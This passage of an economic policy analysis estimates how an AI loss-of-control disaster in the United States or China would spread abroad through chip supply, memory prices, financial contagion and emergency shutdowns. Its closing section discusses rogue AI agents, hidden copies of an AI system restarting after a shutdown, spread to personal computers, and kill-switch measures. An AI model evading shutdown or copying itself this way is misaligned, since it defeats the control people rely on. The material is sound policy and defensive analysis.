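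Losing access to design software would also cause less immediate trouble than the concentration of its suppliers suggests. In May 2025 the US government stopped the three leading suppliers from selling to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July. Chinese firms had few domestic alternatives. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* cites an estimate by the chairman of a Chinese software supplier, now several years old, that Chinese tools had only 2 percent of the world market. Yet there were no reports of Chinese chip plants stopping, because engineers could keep using the software they had installed. But software that runs in American data centres would stop at once, and licences for installed software could run out if a disaster lasted longer than those five or six weeks.

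Equipment would become a problem within months. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA keep engineers and spare parts near their customers' plants in Asia. They also have factories in Singapore and Malaysia. This regional support would cover the first weeks, but a plant in Taiwan or South Korea would eventually need a part that comes only from the United States. ASML's machines also depend on the United States, since their ultraviolet light source comes from San Diego. It is hard to say how much production a plant would lose after three or six months without American support, because no leading-edge plant has been through it.

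Losing other American inputs would matter only after stocks ran out. The purest natural quartz comes mostly from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and wafer makers need it for the crucibles they melt silicon in. Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024, but wafer makers had enough stock to last until production resumed a few weeks later.

The largest early effect abroad would be the loss of orders. The research firm TrendForce estimated in May that nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, would invest about $830 billion in 2026, according to *Taiwan at the Core*. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta account for roughly $740 billion of that. If their data centres had no power, or the government had ordered them to shut down, the companies would have little reason to accept more processors, and Nvidia would then postpone its orders with TSMC.

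TSMC would struggle to find other buyers on that scale. China and the United States have built 57 percent of the world's new data centres since 2024, according to IMF figures in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), and US export controls limit what China can buy. TSMC could offer some capacity to makers of phone and computer chips, but the packaging lines it built for AI would stand idle.

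### If the disaster is in China

Chinese chip plants would stop on the first day too, including several that belong to foreign companies. In recent years SK hynix has made roughly two fifths of its DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung has made a similar share of its flash memory in Xi'an. Counting CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, plants in China make perhaps a sixth to a fifth of the world's DRAM. A table of market shares by company headquarters would show only CXMT's 9 percent as Chinese.

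Finished chips usually travel by air, so a foreign buyer would depend almost entirely on its own stocks. A Polish factory waiting for Chinese motors, by contrast, would be protected by a month of deliveries still at sea.

The car industry provides the best evidence of what happens when older types of chip run short. A modern car contains a thousand or more chips, most of them cheap. In spring 2020 carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers used the capacity to supply makers of laptops and other electronics, and had little to spare when car sales recovered. The Texas storm, a fire at a Japanese plant and lockdowns in Malaysia, where many companies package chips, then made the shortage worse. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales, equal to about 0.2 percent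 of world output.

A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip buyer held less than five days' supply in 2021, down from 40 days in 2019. Toyota had built up reserves after the 2011 earthquake, which kept its plants running fairly normally until the summer. In August it too had to cut its planned September output by 40 percent.

World chip production was at a record high during the 2021 shortage, which arose because factories were making different chips from the ones carmakers wanted. Losing Chinese production would reduce the total supply, and would probably hurt carmakers more. Even if it stopped half of all car production outside China for three months, the loss would be about 7.5 million vehicles, almost exactly the same as in 2021. If Chinese output fell by 10 percent, that loss would add only 0.02 or 0.03 to the spillover rate. Makers of machinery, appliances and medical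 equipment would also lose output, so the total effect of missing chips could be several times larger, though this is guesswork.

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia in October 2025 showed how quickly trouble in China can stop a foreign factory. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, and it makes simple components that cost a few cents each. In late September, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company because it feared the owner would move Nexperia's technology out of Europe. On 4 October, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut European carmakers off from chips partly made in Europe.

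Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico on 28 October, 24 days after the ban, and reduced output in the United States and Canada. The ban affected only one mid-sized company, and every other supplier of such parts was still working. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, but in an AI disaster in China, no government could end the shortage by granting an exemption.

Refined materials would take longer to run short. China produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which goes into radio chips for phones and some power electronics, and it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Ordinary silicon processors contain very little gallium or rare earths. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the United States $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of its GDP.

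Rare earths matter more, mainly because manufacturers need them for magnets in electric motors. When China began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, Ford and Suzuki had to halt production of some models within about seven weeks. Chipmaking machines also need these magnets, so a long shortage would delay deliveries of new machines before it stopped existing plants.

China also bought $11 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026, 30 percent of the world total, according to industry figures in *Taiwan at the Core*. Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers would lose those sales for as long as Chinese chipmakers lacked the money or electricity to expand.

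Chips made elsewhere would also have trouble reaching consumers. A large part of South Korea's memory exports goes to China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia for assembly, according to AMRO (2026), a research organisation that monitors Asian economies. China assembles most of the world's phones and laptops. If those plants closed, Korean memory makers would have too few customers even if their own factories kept running.

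### The memory shortage of 2026

Chip buyers outside AI already face a severe shortage, caused mainly by AI data centres. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's DRAM and flash capacity, according to forecasts by the market researcher IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* puts memory costs at more than four times their level a year earlier.

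IDC's December forecasts show the effect on phones and computers. The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and the computer shipments for 2025 are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
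| Personal computers shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The shortage has also hurt companies that make other parts. Phone makers that are short of memory need fewer processors, and shipments of phone processors will fall by nearly 20 percent in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026).

An American disaster that halted AI construction would ease this shortage. Some memory could go to other buyers almost at once, because servers and personal computers use similar DRAM chips. Phones can't use high-bandwidth memory, but manufacturers could switch production lines to other types and produce the first wafers a few months later. Without such a disaster, IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Phone makers in China and South Korea would gain, as would people in poorer countries who can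 no longer find a cheap phone.

If the average phone price returned to its 2025 level, buyers would save at most about $140 billion a year at 2026 sales, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. The actual saving would be smaller, because part of the rise in the average comes from cheap phones disappearing from shops. Most of the saving would be lost revenue for memory makers, so the world as a whole would gain only from the extra phones and computers that factories could build. Computer makers would still be waiting for Intel's American plants to restart.

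A disaster in China would probably make memory scarcer at first, because it would stop the DRAM plants there while American cloud companies kept buying. Chinese data centres would need less memory, but China's four largest cloud companies account for only a small part of the $830 billion. Phone makers would also need less, but only because their assembly plants had closed, so the drop in demand would not make phones easier to buy.

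### How dependent are South Korea and Taiwan?

The IMF found in October 2026 that South Korea and Taiwan supply 62 percent of net trade in computing hardware for AI, as IANS reports. The United States and China buy most of this hardware. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

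The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026, after 8.8 percent in 2025. If it would have grown by 3 percent a year without AI, the boom adds about 13 percent to its output over the two years, and a sudden end to American orders would put much of that at risk. Losing all of it would cause a deep depression in Taiwan but reduce world output by only about 0.1 percent. The working range for trade spillovers already includes part of this loss, because it counts the fall in American imports.

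South Korea is expected to grow more modestly, by 3.3 percent, but the boom has greatly increased its income. The IMF expects its current-account surplus, roughly what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there, to rise from 6.5 percent of output in 2025 to 18.8 percent in 2026 (Kim, 2026, *IMF lifts Korean growth forecast to 3.3%*).

The reason is the price of memory. DRAM revenue rose by 369 percent in a year, ifeng reports, although shipments grew by only about 4 percent. *Third-quarter DRAM revenue up 24.5%* (Park, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM in the third quarter. At that pace, their yearly DRAM sales would equal more than a quarter of South Korea's 2025 GDP.

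If DRAM prices fell by about three quarters, back to their level of a year earlier, the two companies would lose nearly $400 billion a year in sales, about a fifth of South Korea's 2025 output. But they would have little reason to close plants. Park's *CXMT takes 9% of the DRAM market* (2026) reports that CXMT's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was almost 90 percent in the third quarter. CXMT could cut its prices by three quarters and still cover those costs.

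Economic growth figures exclude changes in prices, so South Korea's official output would fall by much less than its income. Its customers would keep most of the difference by paying less. Because a spillover rate counts only output, it would miss much of what South Koreans would lose.

Long-term contracts might reduce memory makers' losses. Park reports that about half of DRAM purchases are made under such contracts, but the terms described limit how far prices can rise. A contract may also give the seller little protection if the buyer's data centres are shut down and the buyer can argue that the disaster released it from the deal. If memory became cheap after a disaster, makers would invest less, which might lead to another shortage a few years later. After the last glut, they cut capital spending from $66 billion in 2022 to $55 billion in 2023, according to *Taiwan at the Core*.

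The chip boom has not reached most South Korean households, as Jun (2026) reports in *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3% as chip exports outweigh war impact*. The gains have gone mainly to Samsung and SK hynix, and retail sales in August were slightly lower than a year earlier. A fall in chip income would therefore do less immediate damage to ordinary spending. Shareholders, many of them in other countries, would take much of the first loss. But exports other than chips and cars barely grew between 2011 and 2025, so South Korea has few other industries ready to make up for lost chip exports.

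## How would the shock spread through financial markets?

If chip income fell, shareholders around the world would take the first loss, and they would hear the news within minutes. A fund manager in London could sell immediately, while a factory would take weeks to run out of parts. Financial contagion is economists' term for the spread of losses and panic from one country's markets or banks to another's.

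The shock would spread in four ways: foreign owners of shares and bonds would lose wealth, investors would sell other assets to cover their losses, banks and funds would stop lending to each other, and borrowers everywhere would need dollars at once. A disaster in the United States would set off all four. China has far fewer foreign investors, so the shock from a disaster there would spread mainly through fear.

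### Foreign owners of American shares

Foreigners held about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, according to the US Treasury's yearly survey. Share prices rose by about a quarter over the following 18 months, so the figure is now probably above $20 trillion, or nearly a quarter of what the rest of the world produces in a year. Foreigners also own more than $9 trillion of US government bonds (Treasuries).

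Many of these owners never decided to invest in AI. American companies make up more than 60 percent of the standard world share indexes. In late 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up about 37 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. A Danish saver who buys a fund that follows a world index therefore has roughly a fifth of that money in these seven companies.

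The US stock market has also grown much faster than the US economy. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026), in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, put the market's value at 226 percent of US output, up from 132 percent in 2001. They estimate that shares are only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, because today's companies earn much more. This lower overvaluation is reassuring about a crash caused by disappointing profits, but less so about an AI disaster, which would destroy actual earnings.

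Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's chief economist, estimated in The Economist in 2025 that a crash today on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. Foreign investors could lose more than $15 trillion, about 20 percent of the rest of the world's GDP, according to the excerpt in Avebarna's *anais do capitalismo mais que tardio 31* (2025).

The estimate of foreign losses looks high if it covers only listed shares. The S&P 500 fell by nearly half in the dot-com crash, and a similar fall would erase nearly $10 trillion of the $20 trillion in American shares that foreigners hold. The estimate may also include foreign companies' stakes in American businesses, which are worth nearly as much as those shares.

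A $15 trillion loss of wealth would reduce foreign output by much less than $15 trillion, because people cut their spending by only a fraction of what they lose on paper. Gopinath expects the crash to take 3.5 percentage points off American consumption growth. That is about $700 billion, or 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth Americans would lose. If foreigners reacted the same way, they would spend about $500 billion less, equal to 0.6 percent of their output.

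The true figure is probably lower, since pension funds and governments own many of the shares. Norway's government, for example, aims to spend about 3 percent of its oil fund each year, so a loss of $100 billion would lower its spending target by only $3 billion.

### Forced sales of other assets

Investors who have borrowed money react faster. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of American shares and $100 million of Brazilian government bonds. Its investors put in $50 million, and a bank lent the other $150 million on condition that the investors' stake stays at or above a quarter of the fund's assets. American shares then fall by 20 percent.

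| $ million | Before | After the fall | After selling bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shares | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Brazilian bonds | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Total assets | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Loan from the bank | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| Investors' own money | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Own money as a share of assets | 25% | 17% | 25% |

The fund has lost $20 million, all of it in the United States, but must sell $60 million of assets to meet the bank's requirements. It would rather not sell shares whose price has just collapsed, and it can't if the disaster has closed the New York exchanges. So it sells $60 million of Brazilian bonds instead.

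If many funds sell their bonds and the price falls by 5 percent, the fund loses another $2 million on the bonds it kept and has to sell $6 million more. A Brazilian pension fund that has never owned an American share also takes a loss, and Brazil's government pays more to borrow.

Most investors borrow less than this, or not at all. But pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers and hold more assets that are hard to sell quickly, according to the IMF blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). If these funds and insurers all needed cash in the same week, they would all sell whatever still had a buyer.

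In November 2026, the Bank of England similarly warned that in a severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to cut their borrowing by selling other assets, including government bonds (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

Markets went through a smaller shock in November, when companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week. Some hedge funds reduced their borrowing, which made the fall worse, but the effect on other markets was limited. That limited effect is mildly encouraging, but the crash Gopinath describes would be almost nine times as large, and prices soon recovered part of the November loss.

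### When lenders stop lending

Banks lend to each other overnight because they expect the money back in the morning. If a bank suspects hidden losses at another bank, refusing to lend is safer than charging a higher rate. When it can't tell which banks have the losses, it stops lending to sound banks too. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks paid a premium of about 0.1 percentage points to borrow dollars from each other for three months. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the premium rose above 3.5 points.

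The way AI companies borrow would make the losses hard to find. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which agrees to rent a data centre full of the chipmaker's processors. The data centre's owner issues bonds backed by that agreement, and a Japanese insurer buys them. If the US government orders the AI company to shut down its models, the company has no income and stops paying rent. The bonds lose much of their value, and the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

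Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 such circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The Bank of England estimates, as reported by Dow Jones, that the largest cloud companies alone will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. These companies owe or have promised more than $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, such as some leases and guarantees. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to another.

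Banks could probably bear the losses from an ordinary AI crash. The IMF's October 2026 stress tests suggested that the world's banks as a group would keep enough capital through an "AI-led correction", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). But in the IMF's adverse scenario, banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets would fall below their regulatory minimum for capital, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

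Banks also lend heavily to funds and other companies that make loans. Bank lending to these firms grew by 18 percent in the United States in 2026. Some of the funds have promised to lend companies money on demand, and in a crisis those companies would all ask for it while the funds were struggling to borrow. A German manufacturer with a credit line from an American fund might then be unable to draw on it.

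### The scramble for dollars

Companies and governments outside the United States owe more than $13 trillion in dollars. They normally repay old loans by taking out new ones, and when lending stops they have to buy the dollars instead. This raises the dollar's value, which makes dollar debt harder to repay for borrowers who earn other currencies. An Indonesian airline that earns rupiah and owes $100 million needs 10 percent more rupiah to repay the loan if the dollar rises 10 percent against the rupiah, even if it still sells every seat.

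European banks were the most exposed in 2008 because they had bought large amounts of American mortgage debt with dollars borrowed for days or weeks at a time. After Lehman failed, few lenders would renew those loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create unlimited euros, but not the dollars these banks needed.

The US Federal Reserve solved the problem with currency swaps. It gave the ECB dollars in exchange for euros, the ECB lent the dollars to its banks, and the two central banks later reversed the exchange at the same rate. The Federal Reserve arranged such swaps with 14 central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008.

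Only the central banks of the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland have permanent swap lines with the Federal Reserve. South Korea, Brazil and Mexico got temporary ones in 2008 and 2020. India and Indonesia would have to rely on their own reserves unless the Federal Reserve decided to help.

Poorer countries tend to suffer first when investors become nervous. After the Iran war began in 2026, the dollar rose, and assets in emerging markets fell more than most, especially in countries that import commodities. The IMF responded in April by urging central banks to strengthen their swap lines.

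### The IMF's scenario for a fall in AI shares

The best-known estimate of an AI crash's effect on the world economy is much milder than Gopinath's. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January, estimates that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with generally tighter credit, would reduce world growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points.

The scenario, from the IMF's October 2025 outlook, assumes that American share prices fall modestly, partly because investors lower their expectations of AI. Companies in advanced economies and China pay an extra 0.5 percentage points to borrow, and those in other emerging economies pay an extra 1 point. These conditions last for two years.

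The IMF breaks down the effects by region only for a larger shock, in which governments also pay more to borrow. That shock lowers world investment by 3 percent and world output by 0.6 percent in 2026. The United States and the euro area lose about as much as the world average. Emerging economies other than China lose more, because their companies' borrowing costs rise more. China loses less, because the scenario does not raise the premium its government pays on long-term debt.

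The IMF's scenario assumes higher borrowing costs in every region. It therefore shows what tight credit does once it has spread, but not how much of it would come from a fall in American AI shares. This means the scenario can't establish that a crash in those shares would hurt Europe as much as the United States. Adrian and Gourinchas expect a more severe crash to do most of its damage in the United States and Asia, where technology companies are concentrated. Poor countries with few technology companies would still face weaker exports and more expensive loans.

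The IMF repeats the warning about AI profits in its October 2026 outlook, according to Hou's *IMF: Global growth slows to 3.1%, inflation risk returns* (2026). One of the outlook's risk scenarios covers stress in commodity and bond markets, which shows how the IMF's worries have widened since the Iran war.

An American disaster would tighten credit far more than the IMF assumed. In March 2020, the gap between the interest rates that good-quality American companies and the US government paid to borrow widened by about 3 percentage points within weeks. It narrowed quickly after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, so over the next year it averaged perhaps 1 point above normal. In the year after Lehman's failure, it averaged more than 3 points above normal.

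If losses grow in proportion to the rise in borrowing costs, a 1-point rise would reduce output abroad by about 0.8 percent and a 3-point rise by about 2.4 percent. A loss of 1 to 3 percent, or a spillover rate of 0.1 to 0.3, therefore seems reasonable for the American case. This would add to the losses through trade, though the two overlap somewhat. The calculation is rough, and the upper end depends heavily on whether the Federal Reserve could act.

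### A crash with the payment system down

In the American reference case, payments stop for several weeks. In an ordinary crash, by contrast, prices fall because investors learn that AI companies will earn less than they hoped, but everyone can still trade, banks stay open, and the central bank can lend.

A payment failure at US banks would directly affect other countries. When a Thai importer pays a South Korean supplier in dollars, the money usually passes between accounts at banks in New York. If those banks can't make payments, the supplier doesn't get its money, even though neither company has lost anything and both governments are working normally. The Federal Reserve's main payment system alone moves more than $4 trillion on a typical day. Foreign banks could record what they owed each other and settle later, but only as long as they trusted each other to pay.

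In November 1985, a software fault at the Bank of New York caused a small failure of this kind. The bank could receive and pay for government bonds but could not deliver them to buyers and collect its money. By evening it was short of more than $20 billion, which the Federal Reserve lent it overnight. The bank was solvent, but it needed a central bank that could make a very large loan within a few hours.

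The attacks of 11 September 2001 closed the New York Stock Exchange for four trading days. European exchanges stayed open, and German shares fell by 8.5 percent that afternoon. The Federal Reserve lent about $45 billion through its emergency window the next day, and within three days it had arranged currency swaps of up to $90 billion with the ECB and the central banks of Britain and Canada. American shares fell by about 7 percent when trading resumed, but no financial crisis followed.

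Both precedents are reassuring only because the Federal Reserve was working. In an AI disaster, its officials could agree to a swap with the ECB by phone, but a German bank would still need a working American payment system to use the dollars. Many foreign central banks also keep their Treasuries at the New York Fed, so they might be unable to sell them when they needed to. They could still lend their own currencies freely, which would keep domestic payments going in Frankfurt or Tokyo.

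Governments would also have less money for a rescue. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt, rising inflation and higher borrowing costs leave policymakers much less able to support their economies than in the past.

Closing the markets could also help. Nobody can sell in a panic on a closed exchange, and lenders could agree to suspend their demands. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week, and share prices jumped by 15 percent on the day the stock exchange reopened. By then the government had checked which banks were sound, and people trusted its findings. After a loss of control, officials would have to convince investors that the AI system was no longer in the banks' computers, which could take much longer than a week.

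Trust in AI companies outside the United States would also fall. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said weaker public trust in AI was one of the things that could make AI investment a threat to financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A European AI company that had no part in the disaster might be unable to borrow, particularly if investors expected its own government to restrict AI next.

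### Would investors still run to the dollar?

The 2008 crisis began in the United States, yet the dollar rose and so did the price of Treasuries. Investors thought that American government debt was the safest thing they could own, even though American mortgages had caused the trouble. (Some of the money came from Americans who sold foreign assets and brought the proceeds home, so it was not simply a rush of foreigners into the country.)

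This helped to protect other countries' wealth. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey showed that the United States works a little like an insurer for the rest of the world. Americans owned many foreign shares and businesses, which lost value in the crisis, while foreigners owned mostly American bonds, many of which held their value or gained. Gourinchas and Rey, with Nicolas Govillot, calculated that the US net position with the rest of the world worsened by about 19 percent of US output between late 2007 and early 2009. Foreigners would otherwise have borne that loss of nearly $3 trillion.

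The insurance would probably pay out much less today, because foreigners now hold more of their American investments in shares. In mid-2008 they held about $3 trillion of American shares, less than a third of their American shares and bonds combined. By mid-2024 shares made up more than half. Foreigners also own more American shares than Americans own foreign ones, so if every stock market fell by half, foreigners would lose more on American shares than Americans would lose on foreign ones. Gourinchas himself warned, in the blog post with Adrian, that a sharp fall in American shares could now cause sizable losses outside the United States.

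Bonds may not hold their value either. After President Trump announced very high tariffs in April 2025, American shares, Treasuries and the dollar fell together. The interest rate on ten-year Treasuries rose by about half a percentage point in a week, whereas it fell in most earlier panics. The same thing happened in January 2026, according to *Scenario Analysis* (2026) by MSCI, which compiles share indexes. MSCI estimates that in a severe version of such an episode, a typical global portfolio would lose 13 percent in dollars and 19 percent in euros. The loss would be larger in euros because the dollar would also fall.

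*Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, 2026) finds that shares and bonds have increasingly fallen together in sharp market drops since about the end of 2019. The IMF's stability report of April 2026 attributes this to more frequent supply shocks. When goods run short, prices rise and central banks may have to raise interest rates, so bonds lose value along with shares. A drop in consumer spending instead lowers inflation, and central banks cut rates, which raises the value of existing bonds.

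The 2008 financial crisis is a poor guide to how this shock would spread. The AI disaster would be mostly a supply shock, and the US government would have to borrow a great deal to repair the damage. Treasuries also exist only as electronic records, so investors would have to believe that the AI systems had not tampered with them.

If the disaster struck the United States, the dollar would probably rise in the first days or weeks, at least in trading outside the country. People who owe dollars would need them whatever they thought of the United States, and a broken payment system would make dollars scarcer. Treasury prices would be more likely to fall, because holders who needed cash would sell. They did so in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to buy more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks. Once the rush for cash ended, the dollar could fall a long way.

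If the dollar and Treasuries permanently lost their appeal, some other countries would gain. The IMF's October 2025 outlook includes a case in which investors want fewer American assets and move their money elsewhere. Interest rates outside the United States fall, and output in the euro area rises slightly. A German company could then borrow at a lower rate, though a German insurer that owned Treasuries would have lost money.

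### If the disaster is in China

Foreigners would lose much less on Chinese investments. They own roughly $1 trillion of shares and bonds in mainland China, about a thirtieth of what they own in the United States, because China has capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money in and out of a country. Foreigners have to buy mainland shares through approved channels, and Chinese citizens may normally buy only $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year.

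Hong Kong is the main way around these limits. It has no capital controls, its currency is tied to the dollar, and Chinese companies make up most of the value of its stock market. Foreigners hold their Tencent and Alibaba shares there or in New York. Chinese companies also make up more than a quarter of the usual emerging-market indexes, so a fund that lost money on them might sell Brazilian or Indian assets, as in the earlier example.

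The Shanghai crash of 2015 shows that fear can matter far more than direct losses. Mainland share prices had more than doubled in a year, largely because small investors were buying with borrowed money. They peaked on 12 June and fell by almost a third in less than four weeks. Foreigners owned less than 2 percent of the market, and American shares fell by only about 2 percent in the same period.

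Then, on 11 August, China's central bank let the yuan fall by nearly 2 percent in a day, the largest drop in two decades. Investors took it as a sign that the economy was in worse trouble than the government admitted. On 24 August, Shanghai shares fell by 8.5 percent, American shares fell by 3.9 percent, and oil fell to its lowest price in six years. Within about a week, American shares had lost 11 percent. In September the Federal Reserve put off raising interest rates, partly because of these events.

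The financial panic by itself did little lasting harm outside China. American shares were back to their earlier level by early November, and the US economy kept growing. Exporters of oil and metals had a harder time, but they were already suffering from low prices.

An AI disaster would be far worse than a stock market crash and a small devaluation. Investors would know that Chinese output had really collapsed, and they might ask whether similar AI systems in their own countries were safe. China might also have to sell some of its more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves to pay for food, fuel and generators. In 2015 its reserves fell by about $500 billion without greatly disturbing the Treasury market.

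Governments that depend on Chinese credit would have fewer options. China's central bank has its own swap lines with more than 30 countries, and Argentina and Pakistan have used theirs when they were short of foreign currency. If those lines closed, both countries would probably have to go to the IMF.

The big advantage in this case is that the Federal Reserve and the dollar payment system would still be working. Other central banks could get dollars, and investors could buy Treasuries without wondering whether the records were intact. Credit could plausibly tighten about as much as in the IMF's scenario, or up to twice as much. Other countries would then lose about 0.5 to 1 percent of a year's output, a spillover rate of 0.05 to 0.1. The upper end would be too low if the disaster convinced investors that AI companies everywhere were unsafe, because American shares would then collapse as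 well.

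## What would emergency shutdowns and new restrictions cost other countries?

Governments would also question whether AI was still safe, and their responses could reduce output in other countries, even where no machine had failed. The government of the country where the disaster happened might close data centres and withdraw AI and cloud services to regain control, cutting off customers abroad. Other governments might then restrict AI at home in case the same thing happened there.

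An American or a Dutch shutdown order could disrupt a Dutch hospital. If the hospital's appointment system runs on servers in Virginia, an American order could take it offline overnight. The Dutch government might also tell a hospital whose system runs in Amsterdam to switch off the AI parts as a precaution. It could reverse that order the following week, but it would have no say over the American one.

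### What the emergency plans would switch off

Refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt everything in an emergency, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). An emergency stop at a refinery shuts one site, but one at a data centre could cut off customers in dozens of countries.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The paper does not cover geopolitical effects, so the last column below is an inference from what each measure would switch off.

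| Class | Measures | Likely effect abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate or stop one system, disrupting one data centre at most | Users lose one AI service and can often switch to another |
| 1 | Close groups of data centres or cloud regions, cut or separate networks, disable robots | Shops, banks and hospitals lose software and records kept in the country |
| 2 | Shut down electric power and factories | The same, plus the loss of the country's exports |

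The government shutdown in the two reference cases belongs to Class 1. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. A government that counted only the damage its shutdown would do at home would leave out the Dutch hospital and might shut down too much.

The shutdown could also outlast the visible damage. Gruetzemacher recommends keeping the measures in place until the AI system is gone, because a hidden copy could start running again when the computers come back on.

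Shutting down the whole internet would hurt other countries most. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) concludes that this would do massive economic harm and probably need help from operators abroad. Cutting one country off from the rest would also be hard, but more realistic. If that country were the United States, emails from Paris to Berlin would still arrive, but a French company would lose access to whatever it kept on American servers.

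*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut power to data centres both quickly and legally. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Foreign customers might therefore keep their cloud services for the first days of an American blackout and lose them when the generators ran out of fuel. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency, according to *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026).

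A government that didn't know where the AI system was running would have reason to shut down far more than necessary. If the system is only in data centres, shutting them down is fairly simple, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Stopping the system is much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

Officials might also order a broad shutdown without knowing how much harm it would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts responded to a huge cyberattack that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. Players in every exercise wanted to shut down infected systems. They expected serious side effects on American society but didn't know how large these would be, and asked for more analysis.

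In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of a scenario in which an AI system causes gridlock, trust in AI collapses and operators take systems offline. Their upper bound is $25.4 trillion, or 87 percent of a year's US output, which they get by scaling the cost of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico up to the whole United States. Real computer outages are a better guide, because much of Maria's cost came from damage to buildings and power lines, which a shutdown would not cause.

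### Two accidental outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and kept them from restarting. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and many British family doctors couldn't open patient records.

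Repairs took days because staff had to fix many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Parametrix, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, or about 0.02 percent of annual US output. China was almost unaffected because few companies there use CrowdStrike.

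The outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 is closer to an emergency shutdown, because the cloud service itself stopped. Software that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases malfunctioned in northern Virginia, and Amazon took about 15 hours to fully restore service. Users around the world sent more than 17 million reports to the outage tracker Downdetector. In Britain, Lloyds and Halifax customers had trouble reaching their bank accounts.

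Some of Amazon's services in other regions also had problems, because they relied on systems in Virginia for tasks such as changing users' permissions. So a German company that keeps all its data in Frankfurt can still depend on systems in Virginia.

Parametrix estimated that the Amazon failure cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, or roughly 1 percent of what the US economy produces in 15 hours. Many customers waited and did their business the next day because they expected the service back soon. After a loss of control over an AI system, nobody could promise that service would return soon.

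### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

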